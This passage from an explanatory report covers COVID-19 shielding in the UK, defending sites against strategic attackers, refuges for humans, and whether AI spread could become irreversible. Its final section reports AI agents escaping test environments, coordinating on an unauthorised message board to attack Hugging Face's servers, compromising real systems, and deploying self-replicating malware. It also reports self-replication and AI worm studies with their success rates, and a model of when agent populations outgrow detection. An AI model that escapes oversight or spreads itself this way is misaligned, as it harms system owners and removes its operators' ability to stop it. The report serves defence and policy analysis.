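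Another way to estimate the effect of shielding is to compare people just above a risk score's cut-off with those just below it, because the two groups are very similar. But this comparison would not isolate the effect of shielding for QCovid, because the people it added to the list also became eligible for earlier vaccination.

### Evidence from England and Scotland

Three other studies compared deaths or severe illness, and they point in different directions.

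Zarif and colleagues matched 77,360 shielded patients in England with as many similar patients who were not shielded. The shielded patients' death rate was half that of the others in the first 12 weeks, 1.5 times as high over the next nine weeks, and 2.6 times as high once shielding ended. Shielding cannot explain all of the early difference, because COVID-19 caused well under half of all deaths in England during those 12 weeks, and avoiding every infection would not have halved the death rate. The researchers began follow-up when a GP contacted the patient, and doctors were probably less likely to send a shielding letter to somebody who was already dying.

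In Liverpool, Filipe, Barnett and colleagues compared how much death rates rose among shielded people and others during each wave. Shielded people were 55% more likely to die overall between April 2020 and June 2021, but their death rate rose proportionally less during waves. The researchers inferred that shielding reduced the risk of death by 34%. This design is better because it accounts for shielded people being sicker even outside waves, but it still assumes that, without shielding, a wave would have multiplied both groups' death rates by the same factor. Suppose six in every 1,000 shielded people and three in every 1,000 others would normally die, and a wave kills two more per 1,000 in each group. The shielded group's death rate rises by a third and the other group's by two-thirds, so shielding appears to help even though the virus killed the same share of each group.

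The Liverpool team also found a much larger apparent benefit in affluent areas (73%) than in the most deprived (25%). They suggest that people in larger homes could separate themselves more easily. That is plausible, but people in affluent areas were also more likely to have jobs they could do from home.

The Scottish study of severe COVID-19 described earlier compared about 179,000 people diagnosed with the virus to 1.7 million others. Severe illness among people eligible to shield rose and fell with infection in the wider community, so their precautions did not cut them off from the epidemic. The study did not estimate how many deaths shielding prevented.

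Infection counts from Glasgow are of little help in judging whether shielding worked. Shielded people there had about eight times the recorded infection rate of people at low risk, but they were also almost ten times as likely to have been tested.

Snooks and colleagues told the inquiry that there was no robust evidence from England or Northern Ireland that shielding was effective. I read the studies as a little more favourable to the programme.

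 Shielding probably prevented some infections and deaths outside hospital, but fewer than its designers hoped, and none of these studies can say how many.

### Hospitals and households

Shielded people needed hospital care more than most people, and they could catch the virus there even if they had followed the advice perfectly at home. In the Welsh study, 19% had an emergency admission within a year, compared with 12% of the matched group. Suspected hospital infections made up about 17% of recorded infections among shielded people and 10% in the matched group. People on immunosuppressive treatment had only slightly more emergency admissions than the matched group, and no clear excess of hospital infections.

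Hospitals were also using poor guidance. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* finds that the first infection control advice assumed the virus spread by contact and did not properly consider airborne spread. Staff who followed it could still infect a patient across a room.

The risk at home depended on the other people living there. Suppose each adult has a 6% chance of catching the virus outside during the year, and an infected person passes it to any one housemate 40% of the time. Someone who never goes out but lives with one other adult still has a 2.4% chance of infection. With three other adults the chance is about 7%, higher than the 6% risk from going out while living alone. The Scottish study did find more severe illness in households with more adults.

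Few people could isolate from their own families. In the Welsh questionnaire, only a third of shielded respondents said they had always minimised time with others at home, and 35% never had. The matched group's answers were similar. More than 40% of shielded respondents had never used a separate bathroom or cleaned a shared one after each use. The programme persuaded many people to stop going out, but it seems to have changed much less about how they lived indoors, where food boxes could not provide a second bathroom or allow a working partner to stay at home.

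### The burden on people who shielded

About 35% of shielded respondents in Wales said they had always been scared to go outside at the start of the pandemic, twice the share in the matched group. A difference remained in February 2022, when 11% of shielded respondents had not gone out for shopping, leisure or travel in the previous fortnight, compared with 5% of the matched group.

Shielded respondents also reported worse physical health and more symptoms of depression. About 32% reached the threshold for anxiety, compared with 23% of the others, a borderline difference. The shielded group was sicker to begin with, and the researchers had no questionnaire from before the pandemic, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from shielding. The Health Foundation's *Research reveals devastating and lasting impact of the pandemic* (2021) reports that a fifth of the shielded people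 in Wales whom doctors recorded as having depression or anxiety between March and September 2020 had no history of either.

People on the shielding list lost much of their ordinary medical care. The Health Foundation found that planned hospital admissions among clinically extremely vulnerable people fell by 51% and outpatient appointments by 48%. Emergency admissions fell by 32% between April 2019 and April 2020, although nobody had planned to reduce them. Hospitals cancelled care for other patients too, so shielding was not the only cause, but people who were afraid to leave home had another reason to stay away. One person told researchers that their GP offered only telephone appointments, so nobody noticed how swollen their abdomen had become.

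Some people also lost income. Those who could not work from home could claim statutory sick pay, which was £95.85 a week from April 2020, or go on furlough at 80% of their wages if their employer agreed. When the government paused shielding in August, these workers could no longer claim sick pay for shielding alone, and many had to choose between working somewhere they thought unsafe and going without wages. The Welsh evaluation did not measure these losses.

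The burden of shielding matters in judging the programme because so many people carried it. *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths during 2020*, the modelling study of England by Filipe, van Leeuwen and colleagues described earlier (not the Liverpool study), estimated that shielding prevented about 2,800 deaths in the shielded group by December 2020. The programme had spent £308 million by August, or about £110,000 per death prevented. If each of those people would otherwise have lived five more years in good health, the programme saved 14,000 healthy years. But 2.2 million people shielding for five months adds up to more than 900,000 years of life. If shielding made those months 1.5% worse than lockdown alone, the loss would cancel the gain.

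This rough calculation leaves out deaths prevented among other people. Shielding was advice, not law, and some people were glad of it. In interviews, people who had shielded described feeling protected as well as afraid and angry. Still, a policy this demanding for so many people needs better evidence of benefit than shielding has.

The programme's clearest benefit may have come from having a list of people to vaccinate. By the end of the first year, 90% of eligible shielded people in Wales had received a vaccine dose, compared with 71% of the matched group, and they generally got it at least a week earlier. Getting vaccinated also requires much less of people than staying indoors for months.

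### Plans for another pandemic

The National Audit Office recommended easier access to health data, accurate phone numbers and a plan for telling people clearly whether and how to shield. It also asked the government to decide in advance when to offer everyone the same central support and when to leave support to councils. An internal review in August 2020 had already found that offering help to almost everybody on the list was poorly targeted and inefficient. For the November lockdown, the government dropped the national food boxes and made councils responsible for helping people get food.

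The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems*, published in March 2026, lists ten recommendations. One is that all four governments should be able to identify people at high risk quickly, using more detailed diagnostic codes and records that work across GP surgeries and hospitals. Another is that infection control guidance should allow for every plausible route of transmission until there is enough evidence to rule it out. The inquiry also said pharmacies would need funding for any future deliveries, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacy funding for future health crises a 'necessity', says COVID-19 inquiry report* (2026).

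Better data would fix the delays and some of the mistakes in the list, but even with a perfect list, people would still go to the same hospitals, where they could be infected. Snooks and colleagues argue that a future government should consider shielding only alongside effective measures to stop patients catching the disease while receiving healthcare. The Scottish researchers add that relatives need support to isolate with the vulnerable person, which would mean paying people who are neither ill nor on the list to stay at home.

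## What changes when the threat adapts to the defence?

COVID-19 reached many shielded people through hospitals and shared homes, but the virus could not seek them out. A burglar or a terrorist can study a defence and attack where it is weakest. Many threats fall between these two, and a refuge that works well against one kind can fail against another.

### From blind threats to planning ones

| Threat | Examples | What it can detect of the defence | How it changes in response |
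|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Windborne spores, miconia seeds | Nothing | Not at all, on the timescale of the defence |
| Evolving | Virus variants, drug-resistant bacteria, poison-resistant rats | Nothing | Over generations, which can take weeks or decades |
| Learning | Trap-shy rats and stoats | What an animal meets and survives | Within one lifetime, sometimes after one encounter |
| Planning | Burglars, terrorists, hackers | Whatever they can find out beforehand | Before the first attempt |

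Birds spread miconia seeds, and clearing the upper forest does not redirect the seeds elsewhere, so managers can use past dispersal distances to decide where to search.

A defence changes an evolving threat by killing the individuals it works on and leaving the rest to breed. Farmers began using the poison warfarin against rats around 1950, and by 1958 a Scottish farm had resistant rats. Chemists later developed stronger poisons of the same type, including brodifacoum, which was used to clear rats from many of New Zealand's islands.

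How fast a threat adapts depends partly on how much of its population meets the defence. Few of New Zealand's rats ever reach a sanctuary fence, so being able to climb one gives a rat almost no advantage across the country. A poison that farmers use everywhere selects much more strongly for resistance. In this respect, asset protection is safer than suppression.

Rats also learn. They taste unfamiliar food cautiously and avoid it if they soon fall ill. Brodifacoum takes several days to kill, so a rat usually eats a lethal dose before it feels any effect. A trap's effect is immediate, and a stoat that springs one and escapes may avoid that kind of trap from then on, which makes early results misleading. Suppose 95 of 100 stoats enter traps readily and five never do. If trapping removes 95% of the remaining willing stoats each month, about ten stoats are left after one month and about five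 after two, nearly all of them trap-shy. A third month with the same traps would achieve almost nothing. Using several methods at once may work better, as it did for researchers trying to recapture a single released rat.

Human attackers can find a way round a defence they have never faced by watching it, reading about it, waiting until it is weak or picking another target. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) quotes the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001: "the terrorists analyze defenses. They plan accordingly."

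### Two sites and one budget

Suppose a defender divides a budget between site A, worth 10, and site B, worth 6, giving a share *x* to A and the rest to B. The loss is 10(1 − *x*) if the threat hits A and 6*x* if it hits B, so a site that is hit loses nothing if it got the whole budget and everything if it got none.

If the threat is a storm that strikes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the expected loss is

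0.9 × 10(1 − *x*) + 0.1 × 6*x* = 9 − 8.4*x*

Every extra dollar for A lowers this, so the defender should spend everything on A and expect to lose 0.6.

An attacker who sees that allocation will hit B and take 6. The defender therefore has to minimise the worse of the two possible losses. Moving money from A to B lowers the loss at B and raises it at A, so the worse loss is smallest when the two are equal. That happens when 10(1 − *x*) = 6*x*, which gives *x* = 0.625 and a loss of 3.75 wherever the attacker goes.

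| Share of budget for A | Expected loss to storms | Loss to an attacker who can see the allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 6 |
| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 5 |

If there is no attacker, the balanced defence raises the expected loss to storms more than sixfold. A defender who is unsure which threat will come next should choose it only if the chance of an attacker is above about 58%. Below that, putting everything on A is better. The switch is abrupt because losses in the example fall in a straight line as spending rises. If each extra dollar bought less protection than the last, the best split would usually shift more gradually. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses mixed threats of this kind, such as those facing a health service that has to prepare for both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks.

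*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) found that the best way to divide a budget among many sites depends on whether the threat is random or strategic. The best policy against a random threat concentrates money where it does the most good, while the best policy against a strategic opponent spreads money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Both differ from the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion to some measure of each site's importance.

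With two sites, the balanced split happens to be proportional to their values, but this no longer holds when a third site is added. If site C is worth 3, it needs no protection, because an attacker can already get 3.75 at A or B. Giving C a proportional share would take money from A and B and raise the worst loss to about 4.7.

The attacker may also value the sites differently from the defender. Powell (2009) shows in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* that a defender who has to move first should still minimise the attacker's best payoff, measured by the attacker's values. Suppose B is a national symbol that the attacker values at 12, while the defender still values it at 6. The defender should then put only about 45% of the budget into A. The attacker attacks B, and knowing the attacker's values reduces the defender's loss by more than a quarter, from 3.75 to about 2.7.

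### When the attacker's aims are unclear

Defenders rarely know how much an attacker values each site. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005; Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) describes a model in which the defender can only guess these values. The attacker sees the defences and strikes the site where value multiplied by chance of success is highest. Making one site harder to attack therefore raises the risk at the others.

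Making one site more secure can even increase the defender's expected loss. Suppose the attacker values A at 10 and B at only 1, while the defender would lose 10 at A or 6 at B, as before, and has no way to protect B. If an attack on A has a 20% chance of success, the attacker expects to gain 2 from attacking A and 1 from attacking B, so he chooses A and the defender expects to lose 2. If the defender makes A impregnable, the attacker turns to B and the defender loses 6. But deliberately leaving A a little exposed would be reckless without good intelligence about the attacker's preferences.

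A safer lesson is that some sites should get no protection. After 2001, the US Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of the federal grants for terrorism preparedness, which used up about 40% of the money regardless of risk. One official from a rural county in Washington State said the county was receiving equipment it would not use and that Seattle needed more. In Bier's model, spreading money this way can be harmful as well as wasteful, because protecting unlikely targets may deflect attacks towards more valuable ones. Terrorists have switched targets in response to protection, attacking businesses and private individuals more often as governments hardened official and military sites.

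A care home that keeps a virus out also helps protect nearby homes, whereas a building with better locks may send the burglar next door. Owners acting separately therefore tend to spend too little on stopping infections, since some of the benefit goes to other people, and may spend too much on deflecting attackers. A central authority can correct both errors if it knows which kind of threat it faces.

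Bier concludes that defending large numbers of individual sites is hopeless. If a thousand sites look equally attractive, each has a one in a thousand chance of being the target, which rarely justifies the cost of protecting it. The defender can concentrate on the few that stand out, or spend on measures that cover every site, which in Powell's framework include border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations. In the two-site example, police work that stopped half of all attacks would cut the expected loss from 3.75 to under 1.9, and the attacker could not avoid it by switching sites.

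Zhuang and Bier add that an attacker can respond to a stronger defence by trying harder instead of going elsewhere. In their model, extra protection sometimes discourages the attacker and sometimes has this opposite effect, so it can prevent fewer successful attacks than a defender would expect from the attacker's earlier behaviour. They offer these results as qualitative guidance because the numbers the model needs are often hard to estimate.

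### Why past breaches mislead

The breach-rate formula relies on an average chance of getting through, but an attacker who plans can choose a time when the chance is higher. Suppose debris jams a sanctuary's water gate open on one day in every hundred. A rat that arrives on a random day has a 1% chance of finding it open, while a person who can watch the gate and wait for it to jam will get through every time.

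A long quiet period is therefore good evidence about rats but much weaker evidence about people. The record can also mislead a defender about where to spend. In the two-site example, the defender leaves B open because it has rarely been hit. Bier gives a real case in which US officials planned to pre-screen cargo at the ports that handled 80% of US-bound containers. This would have covered most of the risk from a threat that arrived at random, but an attacker could have used one of the other ports.

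American risk analysts often scored terrorism by multiplying the chance of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006) argued that the Department of Homeland Security's approach did not treat terrorists as fully strategic and could seriously misallocate money. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that an attacker who knows such a score can make it wrong. For example, if experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who knows the ranking always picks the middle one, the two attacks ranked most likely never happen.

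Keeping the ranking secret does not fully solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender does not know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, everyone believes that attack plan 1 has a 30% chance of success and plan 2 a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut that toll to 100,000 for one plan only, or to 200,000 whichever plan is used. If the attacker can find out in advance whether plan 2 will work, and switches to plan 1 if it will not, defending against plan 2 alone saves an expected 540,000 lives, while defending against both saves 576,000. With these numbers, defending against both plans is modestly better, even though defending only against the likelier one seems the more obvious choice.

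### Copies, secrets and tests

Extra refuges add most safety when they fail independently. An attacker can destroy that independence by studying one refuge and using what they learn against the rest. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a fatal flaw in any one design. If five refuges share the same design, the chance of losing all of them is 20%, compared with about 0.03% if they use five unrelated designs.

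Using different designs also makes it more likely that the attacker can break at least one of them. The chance is 67% with five designs, compared with 20% with a single design. Variety is still better for an insurance population, where one surviving colony can save the species, but it may be worse for care homes, where every breach kills people whom survivors elsewhere cannot replace.

Zhuang and Bier identify another risk for groups of refuges. An attacker who prefers to gamble on a spectacular result may attack several targets together, even if none would be worth attacking alone. Zhuang and Bier suggest that this may help explain why the 11 September attackers chose four simultaneous targets.

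Secrecy can help, but less often than one might expect. In Bier's basic model, the defender does better by announcing the defences, because visible protection at the most valuable sites steers the attacker elsewhere. The model assumes that the defender can divide protection as finely as needed. If the defender of A and B instead has a single guard, who can fully protect either site but not both, secrecy reduces the loss. When the attacker can see the guard, the best place for the guard is A, and the attacker hits B for a loss of 6. If the defender secretly chooses the guard's site each day, with a 62.5% chance of A and a 37.5% chance of B, the expected loss from an attack on either site is only 3.75, even if the attacker knows the odds. This is why airlines do not announce which flights carry armed marshals.

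Deception is useful when an attacker does not know what is valuable. Computer security teams set up "honey pots", worthless machines that look important, to draw intruders away from valuable ones. Real defences can also give information away. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) examines a defender who knows that one site is weak. Spending more there reduces the harm from an attack but may also show the attacker where the weakness is.

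A defender cannot rely on a secret lasting, so it is safer to test a defence as if the attacker already knew about it. Zealandia's designers did something similar when they tested their prototype fence on captive animals. For a human attacker, the equivalent is a team of outsiders who can see the plans and choose their own method. If they fail 20 times out of 20, their true success rate could still be as high as 14% per attempt, at 95% confidence. That limit applies to the real attacker only if he or she is no better than the testers.

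### Refuges for people

Several researchers have proposed refuges for people, so that some could survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) argue that refuges should be isolated, self-sufficient and continuously occupied, because nobody can predict when a catastrophe will begin. Ideally, a refuge would be cut off from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. It might have to make food by chemical synthesis, and an underground refuge would also need to remove waste heat. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) proposes adapting nuclear submarines, which can already supply their own power, oxygen and fresh water.

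In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) is more sceptical about building new refuges. A new refuge makes a difference only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that survivors outside could not. Most proposed catastrophes don't meet these conditions. Earthquakes and hurricanes leave too many other survivors for a refuge to matter, while a nearby supernova could ruin the environment that the refuge's occupants would have to return to. Existing shelters would also provide some of the same protection. Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers, with food for about four and a half months, and a US nuclear submarine can keep more than 100 people underwater for over 90 days.

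Beckstead's main possible exception is a pandemic engineered to kill everybody. Even then, people in a purpose-built refuge might not be the only survivors, because more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live apart from the rest of the world. But the refuge's occupants might be the only survivors equipped to rebuild an industrial society.

Islands can serve as refuges from a pandemic because most human diseases need a person to carry them across the water. A government that closes its ports and airports early enough can limit arrivals to a few people and quarantine them. The refuge then has to last only until the pandemic ends or a vaccine is ready. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states on nine measures of location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand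 and then Iceland, with the others well behind. The study did not assess how quickly each country could close its borders, although a delay of even a week may let the disease in and make the refuge useless.

There is evidence that closing borders can work. Several Pacific islands kept the 1918–19 influenza pandemic under control this way, according to *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*. *Impact of the COVID‐19 related border restrictions on influenza* records that New Zealand went 101 days without community transmission of COVID-19 in 2020, from 1 May to 10 August. Western Australia has land borders and also kept the virus at low levels for most of two years, so a place does not have to be an island. But these places could keep trading while they kept most travellers out. A much deadlier disease might stop shipping too, and one estimate is that losing 95% of imports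 and exports for a year would halve US national output.

Unlike a natural disease, an engineered pathogen can be released at a time and place chosen to get past an island's defences, even though nobody can direct its spread afterwards. If an attacker sent one carrier to each of the best islands before anybody noticed an outbreak, closing the borders would be useless. The attacker could choose those islands from Boyd and Wilson's ranking, which would also help governments to prepare for a natural pandemic.

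A small bunker might stay hidden, unlike an island with millions of people. Baum and colleagues include secrecy among the qualities of a good refuge, mainly as protection against desperate survivors outside. They also want people to be able to reach the refuge when a catastrophe begins, which means telling some of them where it is. The more people a refuge can save at short notice, the harder it is to keep secret. Beckstead thinks refuges would be of limited use against the most powerful opponents, such as alien invaders or runaway AI, which would have little trouble destroying any survivors.

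### What limits a planning opponent

The attacker in the two-site example strikes for free, but real attacks use up money, people and time. If an attack uses resources worth 4, the balanced defence makes it pointless, because neither site offers more than 3.75. If the defender spent the whole budget on A, the attacker could still gain 6 at B. An imperfect defence can therefore be enough, but it must leave no target worth more to the attacker than the attack uses up.

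Planning also exposes an attacker to detection, because scouting a site, buying equipment or recruiting helpers can leave traces. A failed attempt can also end in arrest. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of capture, and the attacker otherwise tries again, the chance of eventual success is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. With no risk of capture, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed. By contrast, killing one rat at a fence does not discourage other rats from trying to cross it.

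The prospect of retaliation or of losing something they value can deter some attackers. Sceptics argue that this fails against terrorists, who may be fanatical or impossible to find, but *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) argues that it can work. In Bier's model, when attackers stand to lose more by attacking, extra defence at first becomes more worthwhile, since a little more protection may persuade them to give up. Once attacks are very unlikely, more defence is mostly wasted, which is why countries spend little on defending themselves against close allies.

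Many attackers would also have no interest in a given refuge, because someone who wants money, territory or publicity gains little by hunting down a submarine crew or an isolated community in the Amazon. The rare attacker who wants everyone dead is probably the hardest to deter, but would still have to reach every group of survivors. If there were 100 isolated groups and an independent 95% chance of reaching each one, the chance of reaching them all would be about 0.6%. The chances would not be independent if wild animals carried a disease to every group, and Beckstead accepts that somebody might be able to engineer such a disease.

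## Could the spread of AI become impossible to reverse?

An AI system that copied itself from computer to computer could multiply like a pest while planning like a human attacker. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported one outside a test network. People also use "the spread of AI" to describe things that have already happened, some of which would be much harder to undo than others.

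### Four kinds of spread

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers regularly publish the weights of "open-weight" models. They can later take down the download page, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Publication therefore makes a model permanently available, but it doesn't make any particular use of the model permanent, because a copy does nothing until somebody runs it.

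Businesses, governments and households are also coming to depend on AI day to day. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) illustrates the risk of depending on a few software suppliers with a 2024 case in which a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. An organisation can go back to working without AI, but this gets harder once the people who know how to do so have left.

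AI agents, which use a model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, have broken into other organisations' systems. Self-replicating agents that no one runs would be a further step, because they would have no company or owner to switch them off.

| Kind of spread | Had it happened by December 2026? | What it would take to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Yes, routinely | Deleting every copy, with no reliable way to check |
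| Dependence on AI | Yes, and growing | Rebuilding ways of working without it |
| Agents breaking into other systems | Yes, in several incidents | Stopping the agents and securing the systems |
| Self-replicating agents that no one runs | No, only supervised tests | Removing running copies faster than they multiply |

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known break-in happened in July 2026. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

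Some experts think "rogue AI" is the wrong description. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, called the incident negligence.

They may well be right, but negligence is common. Anthropic's models also compromised real systems during tests that summer. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

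Neither incident shows AI spreading irreversibly, because the companies were running the agents and could stop them. The Hugging Face case is better evidence that a large group of agents can cooperate in ways its operator did not plan.

### Self-replication in test networks

To replicate, an agent has to get into another computer, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start a copy that can repeat the process. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks drawn from this process. The models succeeded at many parts of it but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

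Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested hacking and self-replication together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They gave each agent a single instruction and a target computer with a planted weakness, and counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests. The table shows how results changed across successive models from two companies.

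| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in about 15% of all its runs. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead of copying themselves.

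Qwen models have copied themselves. The most successful one, which runs on a single data-centre processor, did so in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. In one demonstration it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

One successful chain does not show how often chains succeed, but a separate series with a larger Qwen model measured the success rate of each step. The first step worked in 19% of attempts. Starting from a copy that already worked, the second step succeeded in 9% of attempts and the third in 6%. Multiplying these rates gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all three steps with one attempt at each, but outside a laboratory an agent could keep trying.

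*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, followed the spread for longer. A worm is a program that copies itself across a network. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks exploited. The Toronto worm used an open-weight model to devise an attack for each machine it reached. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Starting from one machine and reaching about 21 in a week, it doubled about every 1.6 days on average, although a network this small soon runs short of new targets.

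Both teams used machines with powerful processors, which are expensive and fairly easy to find. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether household electronics would work instead. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model generated 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that speed, a 100-word reply takes about six minutes.

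They also planted a worm in a simulated network of eight such devices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four out of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but could not combine them. Notes left by earlier copies for later ones raised the smaller models' success at the setup task from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations.

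Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if past rates of improvement continue. They think self-replicators based on small models may be possible soon after, and they expect a population of these to double over a period of days. At three days per doubling, one copy would become a million in 60 days if nothing slowed the growth.

### How far the tests carry over

The tests were easier than the real world. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Nolan quotes him as concluding that the experiment "was engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". Zhou and Freeman largely accept that the tests were easier. According to Saxton, they call their results an upper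 bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

The other two studies have the same limitation. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defences. Palisade's agents knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding enough machines that are reachable, poorly defended and powerful enough to run the model.

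Replication is also easy to notice. Palisade's larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and an alert defender could spot the transfer, the scanning before it or the sudden load on the processors. Air and colleagues reply that companies working on AI move files like this all the time. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, whereas the median time they cite for an organisation to detect an intrusion is 10 days.

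The detection argument is strongest for well-run data centres and much weaker for television boxes, because hardly anyone monitors their traffic. However, AIs running on these boxes would think and spread slowly. The tests therefore show that the steps can work in sequence, but they don't give a reliable success rate for the internet.

They also measured the ability to self-replicate, not the inclination to do so. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute said it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication. In a later Anthropic test, three Claude agents with conflicting goals deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. That is some evidence of inclination, but inclination matters less because a person could launch a replicator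 deliberately.

### When a population of agents grows

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a population model from ecology to ask when a group of agents would grow. In each round of attempts to add new agents, a population of size *N* changes by

*N*(*κp* − *μ*)

Here *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, *κ* (kappa) is the average number of agents that each existing agent adds after a success, and *μ* (mu) is the fraction of agents lost in a round, for example because someone finds them and shuts them down. The population grows only if additions exceed losses, which means

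*p* > *μ*/*κ*

Suppose each success adds two agents and the population loses 10% of its members per round. The threshold success rate is then 0.1 ÷ 2, or 5%. At that rate, 50 agents in a population of 1,000 succeed and add 100 new ones, replacing the 100 lost. At 6% the population doubles in about 35 rounds, and at 4% it halves in about the same time. A success rate that looks poor in a laboratory can therefore sustain a population if agents survive long enough to try many times.

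If the agents work independently, the size of the population does not affect whether it grows, because ten times as many agents produce ten times the additions and ten times the losses. If they share discoveries and divide up the work, they become more likely to succeed as their numbers rise. A small group may then shrink while a larger group of identical agents grows. The critical population is the size at which additions first match losses.

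Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 cooperating agents have a 10% chance of success but need a 20% chance for their population to grow. Each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but the population can still grow once it passes about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that any number was safe.

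Hardening computers, which means making them more difficult to break into, works against both independent and cooperating agents. Suppose independent agents succeed 20% of the time before any hardening, and the threshold is 5%, as in the first example. If they choose targets at random and cannot get into hardened machines, hardening three-quarters of all machines lowers their success rate to the threshold. Hardening more than that makes the population shrink, which also protects unhardened machines. The arithmetic is the same as for herd immunity. In the cooperative example, hardening a fifth of machines raises the critical population from about 463 to about 2,900.

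Real agents could learn to recognise hardened machines and skip them, so these figures overstate the defender's advantage. Faster detection also helps the defender, because doubling the fraction of agents lost in each round doubles the success rate they need to keep spreading.

Crawley and Tanaka describe their work as a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near the threshold. They assume that agents never run out of machines to take over and that a larger population is no easier to detect. In one variation, communication hinders large populations, and only populations between about 760 and 2,610 can grow.

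The benefit of cooperation is also poorly measured. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to one model's results on a hacking test with 1, 4 and 16 agents, at five levels of reasoning effort. In their example, the lowest fitted value gives a critical population of about 1,800, and the highest gives about 90. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem. Those agents were not trying to spread, but the group was far larger than any in the hacking test. That is a good reason to follow Crawley and Tanaka's advice to test larger groups gradually, in controlled environments, before deploying them.

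### Extremely costly or impossible?

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, governments have to decide whether it is worth the cost. If it is impossible, money spent on trying would be better spent on defending what matters.

Barnett applies a similar distinction to whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later wanted to. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make this harder and grades each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. Society's dependence on AI is graded as difficult to reverse, while the release of autonomous models and the release of models capable of catastrophic harm are both graded as almost impossible to reverse. These grades are judgements, and there is little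 experience to test them against.

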